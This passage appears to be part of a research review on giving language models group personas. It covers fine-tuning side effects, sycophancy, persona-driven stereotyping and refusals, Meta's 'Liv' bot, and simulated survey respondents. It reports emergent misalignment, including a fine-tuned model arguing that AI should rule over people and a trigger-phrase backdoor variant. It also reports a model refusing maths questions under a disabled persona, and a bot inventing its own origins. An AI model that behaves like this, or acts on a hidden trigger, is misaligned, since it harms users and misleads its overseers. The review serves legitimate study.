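Before looking for side effects, Zhao and colleagues checked that the training had worked. They counted how often a version chose its own group's most common answer and how often it chose the other group's, using new questions on which those two answers differ. The last column gives the number of combinations of model and trait (politics, gender, education, income or marital status) for which the two rates clearly differed.

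| Method | Own group's answer | Other group's answer | Clear differences, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.1% | 29.1% | 0 |
| Line in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% | 4 |
| Imitation | 37.7% | 30.3% | 12 |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% | 16 |

DPO made a version more likely to choose its own group's answer and slightly less likely to choose the other group's, as would be expected if the version had learned something specific to its group. Imitation raised both rates, so some of its gain may come from learning about popular answers in general. Zhao and colleagues write that the other group's rate stayed at or below its starting level under both methods, but their table shows it rising by 1.2 points under imitation.

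Under DPO, the gap between the two rates was 27 points for the political groups and 7 for marital status. Even with DPO, a version missed its own group's most common answer on 59% of these questions.

### Equal training and unequal gains

Within each trait, every group had the same number of preference pairs, but some groups gained far more than others. The next table shows how often each version chose its group's most common answer across all new questions, averaged over the four models.

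| Group | Original model | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 53.4% |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 41.7% |
| Men | 40.8% | 43.6% |
| Women | 39.0% | 48.2% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans roughly doubled, from 5.6 to 11.7 points. Women started slightly behind men, gained about three times as much and overtook them. Both patterns appeared in all four models. People who had never married gained more than married people in three of the four, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The differences by income and education could be due to chance.

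Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models' existing lean may make it harder to train them toward Republican answers, but they don't test this. The groups' answers may also differ in how much members agree with each other, or in how far they are from the model's answers before training. For that reason, the researchers don't call the unequal gains unfair. A developer who wants to represent both parties equally well still can't assume that equal amounts of data will achieve this.

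### Side effects that cancel in an average

On three of the seven measures (validation, correct answers abandoned and accuracy drop), the changes after DPO depended on which group the training data came from, by more than chance would explain. The other four mostly followed the original model, regardless of group.

The clearest contrast was between versions trained on Democrats' answers, which became more validating in their replies to the Reddit posts, and versions trained on Republicans' answers, which became less so. The decrease appeared in all four models and the increase in three. The two sets of versions ended up about 0.27 points apart on the five-point scale, so a reader would probably not notice the difference in a single reply.

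The Democratic versions also abandoned fewer correct answers when challenged than the original models did. On Llama, the Democratic version abandoned a correct answer on 18.5% of questions and the Republican version on 25.3%, although neither the questions nor the challenge involved politics.

Most versions became more sycophantic on some measures and less on others. The Democratic versions, for example, validated authors more but accepted their accounts of the conflict less. If $\Delta_k$ is the change on measure $k$, in standard deviations, and there are $K$ measures, one can summarise the changes in two ways:

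$$D_{\text{signed}} = \left|\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \Delta_k\right|, \qquad D_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k |\Delta_k|$$

Suppose four measures change by +1, −1, +0.5 and −0.5. Their signed average is 0, which suggests that nothing changed, but the average size of the changes is 0.75. Across the 156 versions, the average size was about twice the signed average. An audit based only on the signed average would have classed 9 of the 52 DPO versions as unchanged, even though each had at least one measure that moved by more than one standard deviation.

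A single measure can also hide opposite changes. After DPO, OLMo's accuracy rose by an average of 11.9 points when the user asked whether it was sure. But it replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 7.3% of questions, so it must have corrected wrong answers on about 19%.

### DPO and imitation compared

DPO produced a larger gain than imitation in 83% of the 52 model-group pairings, and generally changed other behaviour less. The two methods differed most in their effect on indirectness. Imitation made replies blunter in all 52 versions, with an average indirectness score of 1.9 on the five-point scale. The average after DPO was 3.3, close to that of the original models.

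Zhao and colleagues suggest that DPO has fewer side effects than imitation because its loss compares the model with its original version throughout training. The training text may be another reason. A model wrote all the example answers under an instruction to argue for one view without hedging, so imitation teaches a blunt tone along with the stance. In DPO, the preferred and rejected answers are equally blunt, so comparing them should do little to change the model's tone. If this explanation is right, a developer could reduce the side effects of imitation by writing the examples in the original model's usual tone.

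On factual questions the advantage of DPO depends on the model. Lower figures are better in this table, which averages over the 13 groups.

| Model | Accuracy lost to misleading users, imitation | Accuracy lost to misleading users, DPO | Correct answers abandoned, imitation | Correct answers abandoned, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 7.6 | 6.4 | 11.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.2 | 5.3 | 9.7% | 8.9% |
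| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 | 4.5 | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 11.9 | 4.2 | 15.8% | 7.3% |

On both measures, DPO did better on three models and worse on Llama. A developer who picks DPO for Llama because of its overall record could end up with the more easily swayed model.

### When a changed answer isn't deference

In one of the Reddit posts, a father refuses to let his 14-year-old daughter join the school astronomy club. The Democratic version of Llama called him a concerned parent but questioned his reasons. The Republican version told him he was in the right. The training question closest to this post asked whether there is too much or too little emphasis on encouraging girls, and the two parties' most common answers differed. The two versions may have been applying different values rather than deferring to the father. Zhao and colleagues make this point, and add that finding a similar training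 question doesn't prove that it caused the reply.

Validation scores are also hard to interpret. For this post, the judge gave the Republican reply 1 out of 5 because its tone was cool, and gave the Democratic reply 3. But the Republican reply gave the father the verdict he wanted, against the forum's judgment. A tester should record a reply's tone and verdict separately.

The study trained each adapter only once, so training again on the same data could give somewhat different results. Agreement across four models makes the political and gender patterns more credible but doesn't measure how much results vary between runs. All four models have fewer than 10 billion weights, and the groups and survey questions are American. It is unknown whether the same side effects occur in the much larger models that most people use.

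### Hostility learned from partisan text

Zhao and colleagues trained on short arguments that a model had written from survey answers. Posts that people write themselves contain much more than a stance, including how they talk about their opponents. The best evidence of what training on such posts does comes from work on models that are now very old. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", then used a classifier to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative. This is another test whose prompts name no party or other group.

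One study fine-tuned models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. Before fine-tuning, the odds of being negative were 1.8 times as high for sentences beginning "They are" as for those beginning "We are". Afterwards they were 6.5 times as high. The odds of being positive were 1.9 times as high for "We are" sentences before fine-tuning and 4.6 times as high after. A small GPT-2 trained on Republican tweets completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America." Both kinds of sentence became less positive overall, so some of the change may reflect the general tone of Twitter.

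Hu and colleagues then tested whether removing some of the training text would help. They trained the same small GPT-2 model once on all the data and six times after removing half or all of the positive sentences about the writers' own side, the negative sentences about outsiders, or both.

- Removing half of either kind made little difference.
- Removing all of one kind reduced the bias further but not completely.
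- Removing all of both kinds brought hostility and favouritism down to about the original model's level or below.

Filtering therefore works, at least on a model of this size, but it has to be thorough. It also changes how the model represents the group. If many members of a party speak of their opponents with contempt, a model trained on filtered text will be more polite than they are. That may suit a tool that summarises party positions, but not one that researchers use to study hostility between parties. The developer has to choose whether to filter, and should tell users which choice was made.

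### Reasoning errors and toxicity under assigned personas

Side effects can also appear without any training, when a prompt assigns the model a persona. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gave four models 19 personas, such as "a physically-disabled person" and "a lifelong Republican", and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects including mathematics, law and programming. With ChatGPT-3.5, 80% of the personas did worse than a plain "human" persona on at least one set. The physically disabled persona scored 33% lower on average than the able-bodied one. In 58% of the errors under the disabled persona, the model declined to answer, typically giving the disability as the reason, although when asked directly it answered that disability has no link to mathematical ability. The other errors were wrong answers with no visible sign of a stereotype. Telling the model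 not to stereotype hardly helped.

GPT-4-Turbo did better, with 42% of personas affected. One of the three test instructions told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which encourages it to guess what such a person can't do. The guess was still prejudiced, but a developer who asks only for the persona's opinions may see smaller effects.

The other study, *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023), collected about half a million responses from ChatGPT under 90 personas. It is the source of the often-repeated claim that a persona can make a model six times as toxic. On a scale from 0 to 1, toxicity was 0.11 with no persona and 0.64 for "a terrible person". Dictators averaged 0.40 and businesspeople 0.15. Most of the requests in the main test asked for something bad about a country, religion or other subject. The personas were mostly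 famous individuals, so the sixfold figure doesn't predict how toxic a model will be when it answers as a conservative or a German.

Newer tests mostly find smaller effects on accuracy. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measured how the identity named in a prompt changed the probability of the correct answer. Naming a student described in negative terms lowered it by 0.27 percentage points on average, a statistically significant but practically unimportant drop. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), personas had very small effects on classification overall. GPT-OSS improved slightly, but Qwen3 always got worse, and personas especially hurt the models' ability to match the answers of older African Americans.

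Drug safety is a more worrying case. In *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), ChatGPT-4o's accuracy varied among 25 sociodemographic personas. It still varied after the researchers removed cases where the model cited identity as its reason, so searching replies only for stereotyped excuses will miss part of the problem. None of these studies repeats the 2023 tests exactly. Together they suggest that current models are less likely to refuse to do arithmetic because of a persona, but that persona effects can be small on average and still be larger for particular models, groups and tasks.

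### Whether a persona spreads to the default assistant

A developer may want a model to answer as a conservative on request and as an ordinary assistant the rest of the time. How easily the developer can keep the two separate depends on where the viewpoint is stored. A persona prompt has no effect once the developer removes it. An adapter affects every answer while it is on, but switching it off restores the original weights exactly, so the default assistant is unchanged. Training a shared conditional model can also change the default assistant, because everyone uses the retrained weights even when the prompt names no group. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, for example, training on one group's answers made that group's political positions the model's default.

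Research on *emergent misalignment* suggests that narrow training can have broader effects on a model's behavior. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects and argued that AI should rule over people. The effect largely disappeared when the requests in the training data explained that the code was for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of character who would write insecure code without disclosing the flaws.

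In another version of the experiment, the training data included flawed code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, and the trained model misbehaved only when the phrase was present. In a shared conditional model, a group's name could also act as a trigger. If training on a partisan forum makes the model hostile only when a prompt names that party, a tester who checks only the default assistant will miss the hostility.

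Work on *persona vectors*, also from 2025, offers a way to look for such changes inside the network. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait such as sycophancy, then prompt it to avoid the trait, and record the network's average internal activity in each case. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with the trait. If fine-tuning moves the model's activity along that direction, the model tends to show more of the trait. Researchers can also compare training examples with the direction before training, to flag those likely to strengthen the trait. The method requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial model usually don't have.

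Training can also change a model less than its developers intend. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports on 3 December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with emergent misalignment, where an unwanted trait spread further than anyone intended. A developer can't tell from the training data alone how far a trait will spread. The sycophancy study falls between these two results, since training on opinions changed how models replied to unrelated posts, but only some of the changes depended on the group.

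Poor generalisation is also a problem for personas. A conservative persona may answer survey questions as conservatives do, but help a user write a letter to the council exactly as the default assistant would. Testing only for unwanted spread would miss this. Lindsey also notes that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a model's explanation of an answer may not reveal what the training changed.

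### A checklist for before and after training

Before training:

1. Run every test below on the original model, with the prompts and settings that will be used later. Without these scores, nobody can say what the training changed.
2. Read a sample of each group's training text for tone as well as stance. Count hostile sentences about outsiders, and compare the groups.
3. Prepare a control set of the same size from respondents picked at random, regardless of group. Changes that also appear after training on this set come from the procedure and not from the group's views.
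4. Decide how large a change on each measure would stop the release.

After training, for each group separately:

1. Compare how often the model gives its own group's answer and another group's, alongside the tests of spread and correlation in the previous section.
2. Ask factual questions that mention no group, with misleading hints and with challenges. Report answers that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right.
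3. Ask for advice on personal conflicts, after people have checked that the posts don't reveal the author's group. Score tone and verdict separately.
4. Test mathematics, programming and whatever subjects the product will cover. Count refusals and wrong answers separately.
5. Have the model complete neutral openings such as "They are", and compare the tone with the original model's.
6. Repeat the tests with no group named and, if the model uses adapters, confirm that switching them off restores the original answers.
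7. Change how the prompt signals identity. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), personas differed significantly in only 1 of 24 comparisons when a name in the system prompt was the cue, but in 20 of 24 when the user's message stated the identity outright.
8. Measure again after rewording the prompt. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that effects measured under the old wording were a worse guide than new measurements in all six models tested.
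9. Continue some conversations for many turns, since *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models keep to a persona less faithfully as a conversation goes on.

Each version should be trained at least three times, because a developer can't separate the effect of the data from chance with a single run. The tests also have to be large. On Qwen-2.5-3B, the Democratic version abandoned correct answers on 7.6% of 1,000 questions and the Republican version on 10.0%. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, that difference would be about 1.9 times its standard error, just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Testing 13 groups on seven measures means 91 comparisons with the original model, and four or five of them would look significant at that level even if the training had changed nothing. A developer who finds one alarming result should repeat that test on new questions before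 retraining the model or dismissing the result.

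## How the people represented can be harmed

A model that answers as Black women or as blind people can harm those groups even if it shows none of the side effects just described. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) make the most developed case for this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. They argue that the usual way of training language models leads the models to misportray and flatten groups, and that prompting a model with an identity essentialises that identity, however the developer trained the model.

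### The argument from how models learn

The charge of misportrayal rests on the fact that web text rarely records who wrote it. A blind man who posts a recipe or complains about his landlord seldom mentions that he is blind, so nothing links his words to blindness. The phrase "a blind person" appears mostly in discussions of blindness, whose writers are at least as likely to be sighted as blind. A prompt that names blind people therefore makes the language of those discussions more probable, and the model produces what other people write about the group.

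Wang and colleagues expect this harm to be worst for groups whose identity outsiders mention more often than members do. Their examples are non-binary people and people with impaired vision, whom others often discuss, and White people, who rarely mention their race because they see it as the norm.

Critics argue that the training objective leads models to flatten the differences within a group. Pre-training rewards a model for giving high probability to the words that come next, which they say favours common answers over rare ones. A model prompted to answer as a woman would then give the view most often linked with women and leave out the different experiences of Black women.

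This is the weakest step in the argument. As the harbour-road example showed, a perfectly trained model would keep a 45% minority at 45%. Post-training is a more likely cause of flattening, since Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models came closer to the human spread in interviews. All four models in Wang and colleagues' study had been post-trained, so the study can't separate the two explanations. If post-training is the main cause, flattening is easier to fix than Wang and colleagues suggest.

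Essentialising comes from the prompt itself, because asking a model to speak as a Black woman assumes that being a Black woman should change the answer. That assumption is reasonable for a question about discrimination, but much less so for another of the study's tasks, commenting on a friend's post about moving to a new planet. In this part of the study, GPT-4's replies as a Black woman included "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey", while its replies as a White man included "Hey buddy".

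### What 3,200 people wrote

To test the argument, Wang and colleagues chose 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age or disability, and recruited Americans through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. For each identity, 100 members answered questions as themselves and 100 non-members answered as they imagined a member would. Four models (Llama-2-Chat, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) each gave 100 answers per identity to the same questions.

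People and models wrote free-form answers. One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in America today. Two others were about political topics, such as immigration or health care, on which the groups being compared differ most. For race and gender, there were also judgement tasks, such as explaining whether a message is toxic.

The researchers then checked whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or to the outsiders'. Two of their six measures compared wording, two compared meaning, and two compared positions on a five-point scale. With four models, there were 24 comparisons for the question about membership and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows in how many of these comparisons the model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders'.

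| Identity | Life as a member, out of 24 | Political opinions, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, the models' answers were also closer to those of outsiders in 27 comparisons for Generation Z and 26 for women. This pattern did not appear in the judgement tasks, where people's answers hardly depended on identity. In one example of misportrayal, GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision and mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border."

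The counts are weaker evidence than they look, because all six measures score the same answers. In many cases, members and outsiders also didn't differ significantly. Some participants seem to have used a chatbot. One of the researchers judged that a model had written 6 of the 100 outsiders' answers about being non-binary, but only 2 of the members'. The study kept these answers, so some outsiders' answers may have resembled the models' because a model wrote them.

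The comparison also can't show that web text is the cause, because the outsiders and the models were both imitating someone, while the members were answering as themselves. Anyone told to speak as a blind person is likely to bring up blindness, whatever they have read.

The evidence of flattening is more consistent. On nearly every measure, all four models gave less varied answers than the members did. Across 100 answers on a five-point scale, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the points. When asked about being non-binary, the models often wrote about people ignoring their pronouns, as if all non-binary people used "they". One participant wrote about using both "he" and "they". Making GPT-4's word choice more random turned its sentences into nonsense before its answers became as varied as the members' answers.

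When the prompt gave a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "a Black man", answers for Black men and women often moved closer to what members of those groups wrote, though not in every model. Names can't help with non-binary people or people with impaired vision, because a name doesn't reveal either identity.

### The history of speaking for others

Wang and colleagues think misportrayal is worse than an ordinary error because outsiders have often spoken for marginalised people and got their way. Many autistic people want accommodations and less stigma, for example, but parents and carers have often campaigned for medical treatment instead. Some researchers who design for blind people have tested their designs on sighted people wearing blindfolds, who don't get around the way blind people do.

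Misportraying a group can also change how its members see themselves. In 1903, the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois described "double consciousness", the experience of seeing oneself through the eyes of a dominant group. A model that repeats outsiders' descriptions in the first person could add to this experience.

There is evidence that imitations of a social group are more stereotyped than what its members write about themselves. *Marked Personas* (2023) describes an experiment by Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea in which Black and White Americans wrote about themselves, both as they were and as if they belonged to the other race. White participants' descriptions of themselves as Black contained the most stereotypes and generalisations.

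The history also explains why flattening harms some groups more than others. If a model makes all baby boomers sound alike, few people will think less of them. Black people have long faced one-dimensional portrayals, and the idea of intersectionality arose partly because accounts of women's lives left out Black women.

### Whether further training answers the charges

Wang and colleagues make no claim about models trained on data that link each text to its author's identity. Fine-tuning on group members' own words uses such data, so it may address misportrayal, provided that members did write the text. OpinionGPT's forum replies meet this condition only if the people who posted them were who they claimed to be.

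Other datasets, such as PLURAL and Zhao and colleagues' training data, express group members' opinions in words written by a model. A model trained on such data could learn what blind people think about immigration and still justify those opinions by mentioning pictures that blind people can't see. A researcher could test this by repeating Wang and colleagues' comparison before and after the training.

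No dataset of online text can include people who don't write online. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that 37% of the world's population had never used the internet.

Training on answer proportions, as in the SubPOP experiments, partly remedies flattening. But if women split 55–45 on a question and most of the women in the 45% are Black, a model trained only on the label "women" can get the split right without learning that. Someone who asks a single question also sees only one answer, and may take it for the whole group's view even if the model's proportions are perfect.

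Essentialising is the hardest harm to fix through training. Persona prompts, shared conditional models and adapters all use a label to change the opinion the model expresses. Good training can make that change match the real difference between groups, which would correct the exaggeration found in many personas. But it can't justify the choice of label, which the developer makes before training starts. A developer can defend using party as the label for questions about gun laws, because it predicts the answers well, but race is a poor predictor of how someone greets a friend.

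Developers can sometimes do without identity labels, for example when they only want varied answers. Wang and colleagues compared demographic prompts with personality types, star signs, political leanings and short invented biographies, and found that none of the four models needed a demographic label to produce the widest range. Grouping people by their answers, as in the data-driven personas, also avoids using identity to predict opinion. Neither approach helps a user who specifically wants to know what Black women think. Giving that user a percentage is less essentialising than answering in a single voice because it shows that Black women disagree with one another.

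### Personas that put race first

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, published in March 2026, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues audited how models describe the people they play. They asked 126 Americans six open questions, such as "Please describe your average day," then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer as each of these people. The prompts gave four levels of detail, from race alone to a full profile with age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas and 9,072 answers.

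One participant was a Black woman in her early fifties who managed engineering projects. She wrote about raising five children alone, volunteering as a patient advocate and spending too much time in doctors' offices. Given only her race, GPT-4o wrote about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. Given her full profile, it wrote about resilience and often being the only woman and person of colour in the room.

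Narayanan Venkit and colleagues checked whether such cases were typical by looking for words that were unusually frequent in each group's texts compared with those of White personas. The models' words included "Atlanta", "resilience" and "jazz" for Black personas, "abuela" (grandmother) and "salsa" for Hispanic personas, and "immigrant" and "kimchi" for Asian personas. The real participants' words were mostly more ordinary, such as "career" and "tech" for Black people and "science" for Hispanic people, though the Asian participants' list included "math" and "anime".

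This method compared the other groups with White personas, so it was bound to make those groups look like departures from a White norm. The variety within each group is better evidence. The next table shows this variety for prompts that gave only race. It also gives scores from the preprint by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues for how positive a language classifier judged the texts, on a scale from −1 to 1.

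| Group | Variety, models | Variety, people | Positivity, models | Positivity, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.39 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.10 | 1.91 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Asian | 1.11 | 1.86 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Hispanic | 1.19 | 1.97 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| White | 1.68 | 1.92 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

Real people's answers varied about equally in every group. The models came fairly close to that for White people but made Asian and Native American people sound much more alike. (The printed formula can't give values much above 1, so the scores are probably doubled, which wouldn't change the ranking.)

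The models' texts were more positive than people's for every group. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this "benevolent bias", because praise for someone's resilience can carry a stereotype that software looking for insults would miss. The difference was largest for Hispanic and Black personas but smaller for Asian personas than for White ones, so minority status alone doesn't explain it.

The audit has the same limitation as Wang and colleagues' study. Its prompts told the models their race, while the survey avoided drawing people's attention to theirs. People told to answer "as a Black woman" might also have mentioned race more. This weakens the comparison as evidence about what models have learned, but users of such personas will still read the stereotyped text. Penn State's news release, *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report*, describes one chatbot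 as "trained to represent" a Black woman. The audit only prompted its models, so its results don't show how a model trained on Black women's own writing would behave.

Lutz and colleagues found that the five models they tested wrote less varied self-descriptions, with more stereotyped words, when playing non-binary personas. Although the questions were in English, the models answered in another language up to 10.5% of the time when playing Hispanic personas, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups.

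### A test of abstract language

Stereotypes can also show in how abstract a description is. "She is punctual" describes a lasting trait, while "she arrived at nine" reports one event. Psychologists have found that people tend to use more abstract wording when someone's behaviour fits a stereotype. In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) tested whether models do the same and whether a persona changes this tendency.

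Researchers collected 710 pairs of a group and a trait, such as Germans and being always on time, from Reddit users who had said which stereotype was true of them. Six Llama and Qwen models wrote short texts about a person with the stereotyped trait, its opposite or an unrelated one. Each model wrote as an ordinary assistant and as 11 personas defined by politics or generation. The researchers then used word lists to score how concrete each text was, from 1 to 5.

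The trait made almost no difference. When the largest Qwen model wrote as an ordinary assistant, its texts scored 2.99 with the stereotyped trait and 2.96 with an unrelated one. Personas changed the content more than the level of abstraction. Generation X, millennial and Generation Z personas also described their own generation no more concretely than other personas did, whereas people usually generalise less about their own group.

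Sommerauer and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that all the texts were stereotyped because all were fairly abstract. The theory predicts more abstract language for traits that fit a stereotype, but the models used about the same level of abstraction for every trait, so they may just write vaguely. The Llama models averaged 3.06 and the Qwen models 2.92, compared with 3.35 for the Reddit comments. (The paper gives the gap between Qwen and Reddit as 1.21, but the difference between these averages is 0.43.) The study is better evidence that telling a model it belongs to a group doesn't make it write about that group as a member would.

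### Meta's character "Liv"

In 2023 Meta created 28 AI characters with their own social media profiles. One character, Liv, had a profile that read "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". Few people noticed the characters until late December 2024, when a Meta executive told the *Financial Times* that the company expected AI accounts to exist on its platforms much as human ones do. Meta moved to delete the accounts as a backlash grew, as Morrow (2025) reported for CNN in *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies*.

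The Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah published her conversation with Meta's chatbot Liv in *I talked to Meta’s Black AI character. Here’s what she told me* (2025). Liv greeted her with "spill the tea" and described having a White mother and a Black father. When Attiah asked how it celebrated its African American heritage, it described its White mother's famous fried chicken and collard greens. To other users, it described an Italian American childhood or Ethiopian and Italian roots.

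When Attiah asked Liv who had made it, the chatbot described a team of ten White men, one White woman and one Asian man. This widely shared answer isn't evidence of who built Liv, because a language model produces a plausible reply whether or not it has the information. Attiah herself didn't take the answer as fact. Liv's explanation that it guessed people's backgrounds from how they wrote calls for the same caution. It may have adapted to each user, or it may have invented a new family in each conversation because its instructions didn't specify one.

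Meta removed the accounts in early January 2025, citing a bug that stopped people from blocking them. It called the accounts an early experiment. Meta didn't answer Morrow's follow-up questions, and it's unclear from the coverage whether Liv relied on written instructions or further training.

### Performing an identity and describing it

Attiah called Liv "digital blackface", a term for people who aren't Black adopting Black speech, images and mannerisms online. She compared it to minstrel shows, in which White performers caricatured Black people for profit, and pointed out that companies use such characters to attract users while Black creators remain underpaid.

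The objection depends on the difference between performing an identity and describing it. If a newspaper reports that many Black families cook soul food for Juneteenth, readers can ask for the source and Black families can dispute it. Liv's "my mom's fried chicken" refers to a mother who doesn't exist, so readers can't check it. But because the sentence is in the first person, it still has the authority people grant to someone talking about her own life.

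Greater accuracy wouldn't remove this objection. In an interview for NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025), Attiah doubted that hiring more Black creators to make better Black bots was the answer and said she would prefer humans to bots.

One defence of such personas is that novelists and actors also perform identities they don't have. Attiah replies that a fictional character has a consistent story, while Liv's changed with each user. That reply wouldn't apply to a chatbot with a fixed biography. A stronger reply is that a novel's readers know they are reading one writer's invention, whereas a persona offered as "the Black view" or "the German view" is supposed to represent real people. The objection to performing an identity also matters less for a political party, which has chosen and published its positions and can publicly correct a false version.

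### The cost of leaving groups out

Choosing not to represent groups can also harm people. A model without group viewpoints still favors some views, and it serves people poorly if they don't share them. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues give this as one reason for making models steerable.

People harmed this way may never know it. In the Community Alignment example, a grieving religious user gets only replies that don't mention faith, with no insulting caricature to make the problem obvious. If the same model moderates a forum, it will moderate Black users' posts according to other people's idea of what is offensive.

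Wang and colleagues also accept simulated participants in some cases, such as pilot studies, research that would otherwise cost too much, and tasks that would expose real people to distressing material.

These arguments are strong reasons to collect members' views and let them influence a model's answers. They are weaker reasons to have the model speak as a member, because a model can include a religious answer to grief without claiming to be religious. Naming the group doesn't reliably help, as the results for Black annotators in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* showed.

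### Who bears each harm

The people a model misdescribes, the people it replaces and the people who use it have different interests, and making the model more accurate doesn't help all of them.

| Who is harmed | What happens | Effect of a more accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Members whom the model misdescribes | Other people take a stereotype for the group's own view | Reduces the harm |
| Members whom the model replaces | Researchers or officials don't ask them | May increase it, because there seems to be less need to ask |
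| Users | They mistake an invented speaker for a real or representative one | Fewer false beliefs about the group, but a more convincing invention |

Members of a group that the model misdescribes may never use it, so they have little chance to notice the error or complain. A developer who relies on users' complaints will mostly hear from other people.

Replacing people with a model can wrong them even when it predicts their views accurately. Suppose a council asks a model whether to close the harbour road instead of asking its disabled residents. The model might correctly predict that most of these residents oppose the closure, but they still lose the chance to explain why, to suggest keeping one lane open or to change their minds after hearing the plan. Wang and colleagues cite a warning by Geddes, in an article for the *Denver Law Review*, that when prediction is easy, letting people decide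 for themselves will seem more and more burdensome. Wang and colleagues add that easily generated answers can make a result look more certain than it is. With 10,000 simulated answers, the calculated margin of error would be about one percentage point, but that figure doesn't measure how much the model's answers differ from the residents' own.

A notice that users are talking to an AI doesn't show them whose views the persona draws on, or whether it draws on anyone's. Liv's profile carried only the label "AI managed by Meta", and its pictures had watermarks. Another Meta character, "Grandpa Brian", presented itself to Morrow as a Black retiree born in Harlem. It claimed that its developers had interviewed 100 retirees through a charity, but the charity doesn't exist.

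A user can also belong to the group that a model misportrays. *Unequal Voices* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a therapy chatbot that tries to encourage a disabled patient with stories of high-achieving disabled people, and leaves the patient feeling worse. Liv answered one of Attiah's questions with "My existence currently perpetuates harm." Attiah similarly worried that someone struggling with being Black or queer might turn to such a character for support and get that reply.

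## Deciding which uses are acceptable

How badly a wrong answer hurts a group depends on what people do with it. If a researcher tests a questionnaire on simulated blind people and the simulation misinterprets a question, the researcher loses a few hours, but if a council relies on the simulation to place a bus stop, blind residents may live with the mistake for years. A developer therefore has to judge each use separately. It helps to ask who suffers from an error, whether anyone can check the answers against real people, whether the group agreed to the use, and whether users know where the answers come from.

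| Use | Who suffers from an error | Check against real people | The group's agreement | What users know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloting a survey | Mostly the researcher | The real survey follows | Seldom sought, but members still get to answer | The researcher set up the simulation |
| Replacing respondents in a public consultation | Residents | None, unless the council asks them after all | Residents lose their say | Officials know, but residents may not |
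| Summarising party positions for voters | Voters and parties | The parties' published positions | Parties publish positions for voters to read | Depends on labels and links |
| A companion that claims an identity | Users and the group | The person it claims to be doesn't exist | Rarely anyone who could give it | Often that it is an AI, but not whose views it gives |

### The dispute over simulated respondents

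In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can already use simulated respondents for pilot studies and for exploring ideas, where a false lead does little harm. They point out that human data have faults too, because many people refuse to take part, those who do may give answers that make them look good, and some paid participants now have a chatbot answer for them. They estimate that simulating as much data as most experiments collect would have cost tens of dollars in 2024, a low cost that matters most to students and to researchers in poor countries.

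The most impressive evidence that Anthis and colleagues cite is an earlier study of 70 survey experiments, in which GPT-4 predicted how much each treatment would change people's answers on average. After adjustment for sampling error, its predictions correlated at 0.91 with the real effects, compared with 0.84 for predictions by ordinary people. Anthis and colleagues describe this as predicting 91% of the variation, but a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to 83%. GPT-4 did much worse at predicting how the effects differed between demographic groups, which matters most to a developer who wants a model to represent group viewpoints.

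*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known case against replacing human participants with models. It reviews 16 proposals to do so, including three commercial products. The proposed benefits were faster or larger studies (14 proposals), lower costs (eight), more diverse data (eight), and less risk of harm to participants (six). The paper separates practical objections, such as that models invent facts and imitate minority views poorly, from objections that would apply even to a perfect model.

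One of these deeper objections concerns power. Agnew and colleagues draw on the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein, who argued in 1969 that real participation gives power to people who lack it. A study participant can withhold an answer, drop out, complain, or report the researchers to the authorities. A model that replaces her does none of this, so the developer gains some of her power and the rest is lost.

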